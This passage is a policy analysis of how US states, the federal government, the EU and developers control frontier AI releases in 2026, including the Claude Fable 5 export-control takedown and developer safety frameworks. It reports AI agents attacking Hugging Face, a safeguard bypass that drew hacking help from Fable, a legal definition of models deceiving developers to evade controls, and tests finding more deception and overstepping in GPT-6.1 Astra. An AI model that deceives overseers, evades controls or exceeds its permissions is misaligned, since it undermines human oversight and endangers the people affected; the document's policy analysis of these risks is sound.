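A more basic problem is that SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face. The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. Three involve death, bodily injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, and the attack did no serious damage, according to TheWrap's *Rob Bonta*. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless the deception occurs in a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI could therefore argue that it had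 to report the attack only if the fourth definition applied, which would depend on whether its agents had deceived OpenAI itself and how much danger this revealed. Singer and colleagues want California to make sure enough information about serious incidents reaches the government. A broader definition would help, though it would also give officials more reports to sort.

The report's contributors come from the same small pool of experts that regulators recruit from. One of its writers has since joined California's Office of Emergency Services, which oversees Anthropic and OpenAI. Another writer has joined Anthropic, and a member of the report's advisory group now works at OpenAI, so the office and both companies have each gained someone who knows the law closely.

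California's most visible enforcement so far concerns the Hugging Face attack. Attorney General Rob Bonta had already opened a formal investigation into it when he served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September 2026. *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (California Department of Justice, 2026) describes the subpoena as part of a broader inquiry into the company's cybersecurity incidents and risks. The announcement mentions neither SB 53 nor a penalty, so it is weak evidence that the new law works. But it shows that the state can demand answers about unreleased models, and that some of its power to verify comes from the attorney general's ordinary investigative authority.

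### New York removed its release ban

At first, New York's legislature went further than California's. The RAISE Act it passed in June 2025 prohibited large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* adds that developers would have had to adopt safety protocols before release and give them to the authorities.

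Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 but negotiated a replacement with lawmakers, which she signed on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The replacement repealed the original article, including its ban on unreasonably risky releases. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the maximum fines fell by 90%: a first violation can now cost a developer $1 million instead of $10 million, and a later one $3 million instead of $30 million.

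In both states, legislators passed a rule that would have bound releases, and the governor stopped it. There were serious arguments against both rules, because "unreasonable risk" is hard to judge before a model is in use and a mistaken ban would deprive the public of a useful product. A mandate to publish a framework avoids the difficulty of judging risk by leaving that judgement to the developer.

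The final version of New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* contains one condition on release. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the regulator's costs. The statement covers the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, but not what the model can do. A company that ignores the requirement risks a penalty of $1,000 a day ($365,000 over a year), which the regulator can impose only after a hearing. Illinois has copied the arrangement.

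New York's new office may matter more than this filing. It can write rules to implement the act and consider further reporting requirements, such as making developers send it their frameworks. SB 53 gives California's regulators no comparable general power. New York's office could therefore get better information without waiting for the legislature, but its power to implement disclosure duties probably would not extend to approving releases.

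### Illinois adds an auditor

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) addresses the main weakness in SB 53, the lack of an outside check, by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee cannot depend on the audit's result. The auditor must employ or contract with people who understand frontier model safety. It can see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including passages the developer redacted from its published documents.

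The auditor checks whether the company complied with its framework. If the framework sets a recklessly high threshold for dangerous hacking ability and the company respects it, the auditor can still report that the company complied. The auditor can recommend improvements but cannot delay a model. Because audits are annual, a report may arrive many months after the release it covers.

The developer has 30 days after receiving the report to publish a summary and a redacted copy. It also sends the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general, and any access they request is subject to redactions too. The private auditor may therefore know more about a company's compliance than the officials responsible for enforcing the law. An adverse finding could still give the attorney general a documented breach to pursue, whereas California's attorney general has to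 find breaches himself.

OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill, according to the Daily Herald. It passed the Illinois House unanimously, and only five senators, all Republicans, voted against it. This wide agreement suggests that rules on disclosure and audits are politically feasible. It also suggests that the companies did not expect the law to block any release they wanted to make, although they may have welcomed it for other reasons, such as having rivals under the same obligations.

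### What the European Commission can do

The AI Act does not require a developer to get permission before releasing a model either. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the Act's threshold for systemic risk, or of learning that its model will meet it. The Commission can therefore receive notice during training, earlier than the American states receive anything about a particular model. The provider must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, secure the model against theft and report serious incidents.

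Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties in stages. It can demand documents and information from the provider. If the answers are insufficient, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or through independent experts. The evaluators can use the provider's normal interface or deeper access, including source code. The Commission can then call on the provider to comply with its duties, restrict the model's availability on the European market, or withdraw or recall the model. If an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern, it can also call on the provider to reduce the risk.

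The Act words these last measures as requests, but a provider that refuses one can be fined. The fine can reach €300 million for a company with €10 billion in annual turnover, which makes it much harder to treat as a cost of doing business than California's. A provider can also be fined for blocking an investigation at an early stage by giving incorrect or incomplete information or refusing access to the model.

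In late August, within a month of gaining these powers, the Commission sent requests for information. Such a request is the mildest step available and does not mean the recipient has broken the law. It tests whether companies will answer, which is a much easier test than whether the Commission would withdraw a widely used model over the objections of its European customers.

The powers are limited even as written. An order covers the European market, so a developer could keep selling the model elsewhere, and withdrawal does little once people have downloaded the weights. Before the Commission imposes a fine, the provider can defend itself, and it can later challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice. The EU AI Office also has to find staff who can judge whether a model is dangerous enough to restrict. The Commission is best placed to act when a risk is already visible or when a developer's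 documents reveal it early. A developer that completes the Act's paperwork and launches quickly, before anyone has examined the model, will still usually reach the public before the Commission can act.

### Seventy-eight weeks

Even an uncontroversial law can be slow to take full effect. Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, but its audit requirement does not begin until 1 January 2028, about 78 weeks later, and the first audit reports will come after that.

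Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many test results into a single capabilities index. The lead on that index changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, or about once every seven weeks. At that pace, it would change hands about eleven more times before Illinois's first audit could begin, so rules written in July 2026 for the best model at the time would be out of date by then.

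The comparison exaggerates the problem in some respects. A model can take the lead by a small margin without posing any new danger, and most of the 78 weeks are a deliberate grace period. Pritzker signed the bill ten days after the legislature sent it to him on 26 June. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the delay gives developers time to build their compliance programmes and coordinate them with those for California and New York. Illinois could have chosen an earlier date, but too few competent auditors might have been available.

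The stronger reply is that legislatures don't have to rewrite rules about process for each model. A requirement that developers assess a model's risks, publish the results and follow their own frameworks applies to next year's models as well as this year's. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) makes this case for the three state laws, calling mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. SB 53 was in force before Mythos Preview existed, and its duties covered that model without amendment.

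Legislatures can write rules for releases, but this does not make officials faster at applying them. Under SB 53, developers send the state a summary of internal-use risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview about six weeks after its first internal version, so a quarterly summary could have reached the state after the announcement. The public report on a model may come out on the day of release. Either way, officials might not learn enough in time to object, even if they had the power to.

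Like disclosure rules, binding rules can keep up with AI if they are written in terms of process. A legislature could, for example, forbid any release above a set level of capability until a public body has tested the model and made a decision. That rule would apply to each new leader without amendment. Representative Josh Gottheimer's bill, with its 30-day review, takes roughly this form. This approach needs an agency that can decide in weeks, so the pace of AI is a better argument for giving a regulator flexible powers and enough experts than for leaving it with no power over releases.

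### Why Congress has not acted

Congress has passed no binding law on frontier releases, although members have proposed several. Tam describes bipartisan proposals for independent audits, incident reports, evaluations before deployment and ways to shut down dangerous systems, while the administration has mostly preferred voluntary safeguards. Other bills are more drastic. According to TheWrap, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently prohibit developing or deploying AI smarter than humans, and Representative Ted Lieu has introduced an AI Kill Switch Act.

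Most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, which lets a minority block a final vote. If the president vetoes a bill, Congress can override the veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives when everyone votes.

The November 2026 elections changed how many Republican votes an AI bill would need. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who wants Congress to slow AI development, puts the Democrats at 250 or more House seats and 56 Senate seats in the new Congress. On those figures, a bill backed by every Democrat would need four Republican senators to pass. Wiblin thinks this is possible because Republicans including Josh Hawley and Marsha Blackburn have pressed for action. Overriding a presidential veto would take eleven Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives. He thinks it would be hard to win that many without weakening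 the rules until they are not especially useful.

Wiblin cites polling that offers supporters some encouragement. In it, four in five Americans, including almost 80% of Republicans, want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development. But such a general question does not show how voters would react if a product they use were delayed, or whether they care enough to punish a legislator who votes against such rules. Wiblin ranks AI only fourth or fifth among the causes of the swing against the Republicans.

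The dispute over state laws makes a compromise harder. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* says the federal government has actively opposed state regulation of frontier AI, even as states have converged on published safety frameworks. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The White House then issued an executive order that, IAPP reports, aimed to limit those laws through lawsuits and reduced broadband funding. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so opponents of the state rules still want Congress to override them with a federal statute (pre-emption).

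SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, so the content of a federal bill matters as much as whether one passes. If Congress adopted California's disclosure rules nationally and barred states from going further, developers would have a single standard, but Illinois could lose its audit requirement and no state could add a power to stop releases. Americans for Responsible Innovation opposes that arrangement and quotes Newsom's own view that SB 53 "does a little, not enough". A federal law with real power over releases would give states more in return for their lost authority, but the president is less likely to sign it. Bonta argues that state enforcement and federal legislation can work together, and has joined a bipartisan group of attorneys general in urging Congress to regulate large models.

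Legislators can get around a veto to some extent by attaching provisions to bills that the president can hardly refuse, such as the annual defence bill. Wiblin suggests funding the federal testing centre this way. Opponents of regulation can use the same tactic to pass a pre-emption clause. Committees can also act without a new law, by holding hearings and requiring company staff to testify under oath about unreleased models and unpublished safety tests.

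None of this would force a developer to hold back a model. Wiblin guesses that Congress will not have a majority large enough to override the president until there is another incident at least as shocking as the Hugging Face attack. He expects the politics afterwards to be angrier and less technical, with many legislators who know little about the subject. He therefore wants people to draft good legislation now, while there is time to get the details right.

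## What happened when governments stopped or delayed a model?

In June 2026 the United States government forced a frontier model off the market three days after its launch. In April, Just Security had described governments as powerless over such releases, and Congress passed no new law in between. The Commerce Department used export controls, which limit what American companies may send or disclose to foreigners. National Law Review describes this as the first known use of those powers against a particular frontier model.

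### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model, but Mythos 5, the version for selected cyberdefenders, had fewer safeguards than the public Fable 5. The government had received a preview before the release (HSF Kramer, 2026). According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), American officials, UK AISI and other testers had spent a combined thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards.

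On Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly warned senior officials that his company's researchers had got Fable to give them information about cyberattacks that it should have withheld. Amazon is an investor in Anthropic. Fortune (2026) could not establish whether the White House had asked Amazon to run the tests. Officials then spent about 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. They included Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, according to NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*, which draws on Politico.

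The talks failed on Friday. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat". Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable.

The letter barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, from using either model without a licence, wherever they lived. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

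Two weeks of negotiation followed. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable became publicly available again the next day. Anthropic never challenged the directive in court, but Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued the government over losing access.

In return, Anthropic promised to detect and fix security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic also offered government testers earlier access to its models and safeguards, along with staff and computing power for joint research.

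### A private letter with the force of a ban

Exporters normally check published rules to find out whether they need a licence. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security can also privately send one company what officials call an "is informed" letter, which tells it that a particular product now requires a licence. The bureau had previously sent Nvidia such letters about chips for China.

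Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau, told a House hearing in July that other departments had not reviewed the Anthropic letter and had not needed to, S&P Global (2026) reports. The State, Defense and Energy departments do review applications for export licences. Officials could therefore cut off every foreign user with less scrutiny inside government than a licence application to serve a single foreign user would have received.

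Export rules are also hard to apply to a hosted model. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, points out that they are written for transfers of an identifiable item, such as a file, from one party to another. When a person abroad types a question into Fable, the export could be the model's weights, the computation or the capability, and the rules do not specify which.

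The directive also applied only to foreigners, although the danger officials described does not depend on nationality. A trick that gets past a model's safeguards works for an American criminal as well as a foreign one. Americans lost access too, but only because Anthropic could not tell the two groups apart. HSF Kramer notes that Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to allow it to collect citizenship data. If the company can sort its users by citizenship next time, a similar order would leave every American user with access.

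### How serious was the bypass?

Anthropic says the Amazon researchers worded requests in a way that got Fable to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. When Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, many less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the same exploit code. The company therefore considers the bypass minor, but it still trained a new filter to block the technique. The filter works in more than 99% of cases but also interrupts more harmless programming work.

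This is the only detailed technical account available publicly, and it comes from the company that would benefit most from a mild verdict. Outsiders with the Amazon report could check some of it by repeating the comparison on the other models. Officials rejected the argument at the time, maintaining that the bypass unlocked dangerous hacking abilities (Fortune, 2026). A senior official told Fox Business that Anthropic had responded recklessly (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

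The two sides may have been applying different tests. Hoefer distinguishes an incremental-risk test, under which control is justified if a model lets an adversary do more than they already could, from a capability test, under which a sensitive ability is enough to justify control regardless of what else is on the market. Anthropic's evidence is very important under the first test but hardly matters under the second. The incremental-risk test spares companies restrictions that achieve little, but a regulator that waits for proof of a new danger may act too late, because nobody can take a capability back once it has spread. Hoefer adds that the capability test is much easier to administer, so an agency without enough experts will tend to end up using it.

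Nobody outside the government knows which test it used, because the June 12 letter is not public and Anthropic says it contained no specifics. Kessler denied that the decision rested on a phone call. He said the government had assessed the risk itself and, when asked who did the assessment, pointed to CAISI. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Both statements could be true if CAISI praised the safeguards in general but still worried about this bypass. CAISI has published nothing that would confirm or rule this out.

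The restriction on Mythos 5 is harder to explain. A flaw in Fable's safeguards would give the government little reason to restrict a model that had fewer safeguards by design and went only to selected partners. Press reports said officials feared that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos, which would explain the focus on foreigners much better. But Hoefer traces that account to a single source, and Anthropic says officials never raised the issue with the company.

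### The request to OpenAI

On 26 June, while Fable was still offline, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of the public. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) said the company was doing this at the government's request and did not think such a process should become the long-term default. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the request bad news and said the company had planned an open launch.

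TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* traces the request to concerns at the White House Office of the National Cyber Director and Office of Science and Technology Policy. It also cites a report by The Information that the administration would approve customers case by case, which would in effect be a licensing system. OpenAI described a milder arrangement in which it told the government who was taking part.

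The administration cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch on 8 July, twelve days after the preview began. OpenAI had found that the model did not reach the "critical" level for hacking in the company's safety framework. No official has said publicly what the delay was for or what the government learned from it.

No law obliged OpenAI to wait. The company said the preview was the quickest route to a general release, and it had just seen the government shut down a rival's model. Its post also cited uncertainty about the model's abilities as a reason for a phased release, so some of the caution may have been its own, though Altman's remark suggests that most of it was not.

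### The June order and the secret framework

President Trump signed an executive order on AI security a week before Fable's launch. An earlier draft would have given the government 90 days of access to each model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, but Trump abandoned it in May. The final order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), allows up to 30 days.

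The process has three steps, all voluntary for the developer:

- The developer asks the government whether its model is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides, using a classified test of the model's hacking abilities.
- If it is, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to any other trusted partner. The public may have to wait longer.
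- The government and the developer together choose the partners who get the model early.

The order states that nothing in the relevant part authorises a mandatory licence or approval for new models, but it leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact. The export controls imposed ten days later therefore did not strictly contradict the order, but they greatly weakened its assurance. Kessler weakened it further in July, when he said companies now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the order's process.

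The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies gaps that would remain even if the process worked as written. A developer could decline to take part, the classified threshold could be too narrow, or 30 days could be too short to find a danger. The order also relies on existing budgets.

Officials finished the detailed framework by the 1 August deadline and kept it confidential. Semafor reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before a White House briefing on 4 August. Stan (2026) writes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers were largely absent from that briefing, although they would benefit most from advance notice of the rules because they cannot recall a model after releasing it.

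By 10 September the White House had not published the framework. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* adds that neither the government nor a developer has to release the results of a review or disclose that one took place. The public knows that OpenAI submitted its Astra model because Altman chose to mention it. Secrecy makes sense for the hacking tests, but not for the deadlines, the grounds for a delay or how a company can object.

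The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left, and the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published in June from the right, describe all this in the same way. The Center is particularly worried about favouritism. It imagines a president secretly giving one party's national committee early access to a powerful model before an election while refusing the other. Nobody has produced evidence of anything like that, but an outsider would have no way to detect it.

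### "Presidential regulation"

A year before the Fable case, the American law professors Meyer and Sitaraman (2025) described the general pattern in *Presidential Regulation*. They argue that presidents increasingly write economic rules themselves, bypassing Congress and often the agencies too. Their examples include Biden's 2023 requirements for AI developers, so their criticism is not limited to one party.

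They say this kind of rule has three features. It rests on power that the constitution gives the president or that Congress has delegated directly to the president. Courts review it less closely than agency rules. It also avoids the usual rulemaking procedure, because the Administrative Procedure Act, which makes agencies publish most proposed rules and take comments, does not bind the president.

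*Presidential Regulation* attributes the growth of the practice to gridlock in Congress, theories of strong presidential power on both the left and the right, and Supreme Court decisions that make ambitious agency rules harder to defend. It also cites judges' deference to the president on foreign affairs, which gives presidents a reason to describe domestic problems as foreign ones. Meyer and Sitaraman conclude that the resulting rules are less transparent, less accountable and less stable than statutes or ordinary regulation.

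The Fable directive shares the features they object to, although it does not fit their definition perfectly because a department issued it under an export statute. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most decisions under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, including its provisions on judicial review. The directive also depended largely on its foreign-affairs framing, because the government had no comparable power to stop Americans from using the model. The controls were unstable, as the government imposed them, relaxed them for some users and withdrew them altogether within 18 days.

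The best defence of the directive is its speed. Lutnick's letter came about a day after Jassy's warning. No American AI law offered a way to suspend a model, and the European Commission could not use its own power until August. If the bypass had been as dangerous as officials feared, waiting for a statute would have left it open to millions of people. Users lose access for some weeks if a suspension is mistaken, but a successful attack on a hospital or power grid can't be undone.

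Some people who distrust the president find this persuasive. The Nonzero newsletter's writer argued in the Washington Post that the suspension might have been good, although he fears that a president could abuse exclusive access to powerful models. The Center for American Progress accepts that another administration might legitimately have done the same. It wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and access to the courts.

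The need for speed justifies acting before the evidence is complete, but it is a much weaker reason for staying silent afterwards. Officials could have sent the letter on Friday and published their reasons the following week, leaving out the technique. They could also have considered milder options, such as requiring Anthropic to send all security-related requests to an older model until it had repaired the filter. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, blames the lack of proportionate remedies, which leaves officials with emergency controls and private pressure.

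### How Italy and China do it

On 30 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority used urgent powers under European privacy law to order OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT there. The authority gave its reasons in the published order: OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, appeared to have no legal basis for training on it, produced false statements about individuals and did not check users' ages.

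On 11 April the authority published a list of changes OpenAI had to make, most of them by the end of the month. Service resumed on 28 April. By then OpenAI had explained its use of personal data for training, given Europeans an opt-out form and added an age declaration for Italian users. It said it could not yet correct false statements about people, so it offered to delete them. A fuller system for checking ages was still to come. The authority had accepted a compromise, which anyone could judge by comparing the changes with the published list.

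The Italian order concerned privacy, and the authority could find a missing notice or age check by looking at the website. Determining that a model is too good at hacking takes far more expertise. The case therefore shows that a regulator can publish reasons and conditions in an emergency, but it provides little evidence of how hard they would be to write for a frontier model.

China sets conditions in advance through its interim measures on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023. A public service that can influence opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. The measures do not cover systems that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in mainland China.

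In February 2024, a Chinese standards committee issued technical requirements that set numerical thresholds for the assessment. A provider must draw at least 1,000 questions from a test bank, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The service must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample it should answer. The 5% limit prevents a provider from passing with a model that declines every sensitive question.

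These tests are based on 31 risks. The first group is content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the political system, and the others include discrimination, infringement of privacy and breaches of commercial law. The pass marks apply only to what a service writes, so a model that could break into a bank's computers might still meet them all. China's rules appear to be far more specific than the American framework. They serve censorship as well as safety, though publishing the standard at least opens those aims to criticism.

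### Coercion without a technical finding

American officials had more power over releases than they appeared to have under the statutes. They acted quickly, and both companies complied. But officials did not have to show that they were right, and the public record is still consistent with several incompatible accounts of the Fable case. Officials may have caught a real danger and had it repaired. They may have overreacted to a flaw that mattered little, as Anthropic believes. Or the administration may have been quicker to punish Anthropic than it would have been with another company, because of their feud. Officials treated OpenAI more mildly two weeks later, which is consistent with the last account, but they may also have learned by then to intervene before a launch.

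A written technical finding would help to tell these apart. It would need to compare the model with what attackers can already use, the point in dispute over Fable, and identify who made the judgement. Hoefer notes that CAISI already evaluates frontier models, but that a published standard linking its findings to particular restrictions is missing. Unless officials are required to obtain such a finding, they can ignore their own experts.

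Anthropic has proposed part of a standard and is drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The standard would score a bypass by how much capability it adds, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack and how easily others could find it. If Anthropic's tests are right, the Amazon technique would score low on added capability, and a repair would have been enough. The companies have an interest in a scale that rarely justifies a shutdown, so a public body would have to set the thresholds. Still, officials had no published scale to use in June.

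Developers also need to know how to avoid having a model blocked. Anthropic had shown the government its model before release and still had to take it down. Neil Chilson and Adam Thierer, two free-market critics quoted in R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation*, predict that unexplained orders will make companies slow down new models. But a company that cannot tell which models will alarm officials has no reason to delay the dangerous ones in particular, and a good reason to seek private approval for all of them. If OpenAI had not disclosed the government request behind its GPT-5.6 preview, the delay would have looked like the company's own restraint.

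## How do developers decide what to release?

Anthropic and OpenAI each publish a safety framework, which lists the abilities that make a model dangerous and the steps the company takes before releasing such a model. Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023, and eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Outsiders can use the frameworks to follow how a company gets from testing a model to deciding whether to release it, but they can't predict the decision with much confidence because staff have to use judgement at almost every step.

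Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July 2026. The latest published version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting it.

### Which dangers count

OpenAI tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, hacking, and speeding up AI research. For each, it asks whether a model could lead to "severe harm", meaning death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That threshold is far higher than SB 53's, which is more than 50 people or $1 billion in damage.

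Anthropic has four thresholds for its models. A model crosses the first if it can help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, and the second if it can replace the scarce experts a team would need to develop new ones. The third covers models with enough access and independence inside an important organisation to sabotage it in ways that make a later catastrophe more likely. A model crosses the fourth if it can automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of top research teams in fields such as weapons or AI.

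Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking ability, but said the decision did not stem from its policy. Hacking is not on Anthropic's list, which helps explain why. Since April 2026, the policy has stated explicitly that Anthropic may pause development or deployment even when no commitment requires it.

Both companies address their legal duties in documents separate from their better-known frameworks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers laws such as the EU's AI Act and may define catastrophic risk differently. Anthropic has compliance documents for laws such as California's SB 53. A company that broke its better-known framework would therefore not necessarily have broken SB 53.

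### From test results to safeguards

Suppose OpenAI has a new model that may be good at hacking. Staff run automated tests on a version that seldom refuses requests, since refusals would hide its abilities. Before testing, they choose a score for each test that suggests the model may have reached the "High" or "Critical" threshold. A model is "High" if, for example, it can run a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target by itself. It is "Critical" if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help.

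OpenAI's test results go to its Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders from different departments, which can ask for deeper tests by experts or outside organisations. The group can depart from the scores, because it also weighs everything else it knows about the model and the quality of the tests. OpenAI treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do, since users may later find ways to get more out of it.

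If the model is rated High, staff write a second report on how the company will prevent severe harm. They might argue that the model resists attempts to trick it, that monitoring will catch abusers in time, or that only trustworthy people will get access. The framework thus treats restricted release as an ordinary safeguard. The group then judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but the framework sets no numerical threshold for this.

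A Critical model also needs safeguards during development. The 2025 text requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards for that level, but the text specifies none. OpenAI described the safeguards for its first Critical model in *Path to Astra*, a post published on 1 September 2026, two weeks after announcing the rewrite of the framework.

Anthropic used to list the controls that each future level of capability would require. It now considers such lists too rigid and asks instead for a strong argument that the risk is low. It still makes a fairly concrete promise about models that could give people with basic training help with weapons. Protections for these models will be at least as strong as its existing filters, access controls and rewards for outsiders who find a way past them. At higher thresholds, the policy separates what Anthropic plans to do from what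 it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic doesn't promise to follow the recommendations if other developers don't. It reasons that if one developer paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace.

Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold can take as much judgement as deciding what to do about it. Anthropic (2026) concluded in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI research threshold then in force, but admitted that ruling out a crossing took assessments "more subjective than we would like". The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says flexibility is the policy's fundamental design principle. GovAI accepts the change to version 3 on balance, because it prefers a company to be honest about its constraints than to make commitments it would not keep.

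Under both texts, rivals' conduct can also affect the decision. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if it can confirm that another developer has released an equally dangerous model without comparable protections. It must announce the change publicly, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the other developer. Anthropic promises to delay a model if the company is clearly ahead and lacks a strong argument that the model is safe, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. That promise applies only to a model that crosses the AI research threshold, such as one that could replace the company's entire research staff at a competitive cost.

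### Who decides, and who can overrule them

At OpenAI, the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision on a release. The same leadership appoints the Safety Advisory Group's members and chair, and can decide without its participation. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review a decision and demand reports on it, and the board can reverse the decision where necessary.

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member who runs the policy, decide whether the risk assessment is good enough and how development and deployment should proceed. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body of trustees that elects some of Anthropic's directors. The assessment needs approval from both bodies only when the argument for going ahead rests largely on the claim that other companies' models already pose the same risk.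 Like any company's board, Anthropic's can also replace the chief executive, but doing so over one release would be drastic.

The Trust can also request an outside review of a risk report and must approve the reviewers. The reviewers have 30 days to comment and can publish their disagreements, but they can't block anything. Without such a request, Anthropic must obtain a full outside review only if a model crosses the AI research threshold and the public report omits too much for readers to judge it. OpenAI uses outside testers if it decides that a release warrants them and they are available.

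OpenAI has added checks since its models attacked Hugging Face in July. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which OpenAI published on 18 November, describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before it reaches customers. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* would add an earlier check by requiring structured safety documentation before a large training run continues. OpenAI says full safety cases, the kind of argument used in aviation and nuclear power, are an aspiration for now. The people who judge the new evidence still work for OpenAI or sit on its board.

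Developers publish part of their reasoning after they decide. For major deployments, OpenAI promises to publish the scope and results of its tests and the reasons for its decision, with redactions. Anthropic publishes a system card with a new model and a broader risk report every three to six months. It flags its redactions and shows the full risk report to at least 200 employees. OpenAI's promise does not clearly cover models it decides not to deploy, so a company can shelve a model without publishing the evidence. This makes a decision to withhold a model harder to check than a decision to release one.

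### Four models held back

OpenAI set the precedent in February 2019 with GPT-2, a text generator that is very weak by today's standards. It published a version with about a twelfth of the parameters and withheld the full model, warning that people could use it for fake news, impersonation and spam. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November. By then OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and two recent university graduates had already published their own copy.

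The three decisions of 2026 concerned models that could do far more. The table compares all four.

| | GPT-2 (2019) | Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | GPT-6.1 Astra (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the company withheld | Weights of the largest version | The whole model | Advanced help with hacking | The whole model |
| From whom | The public | The public | General users | All customers |
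| For how long | Nine months | About nine weeks, until a public model of the same class | No end date given | Still held back on 18 November |
| On what evidence | Forecasts of misuse | Working attacks on major software | Tests and expert assessments of hacking ability | Tests that found more deception and overstepping |
| Who got access | Four research organisations | Launch partners and more than 40 other organisations | A small group of testers | No customers |
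| What ended the restriction | OpenAI's finding of little misuse | Fable 5, with safeguards against hacking | Nothing yet; OpenAI planned to widen access | Nothing; OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead |

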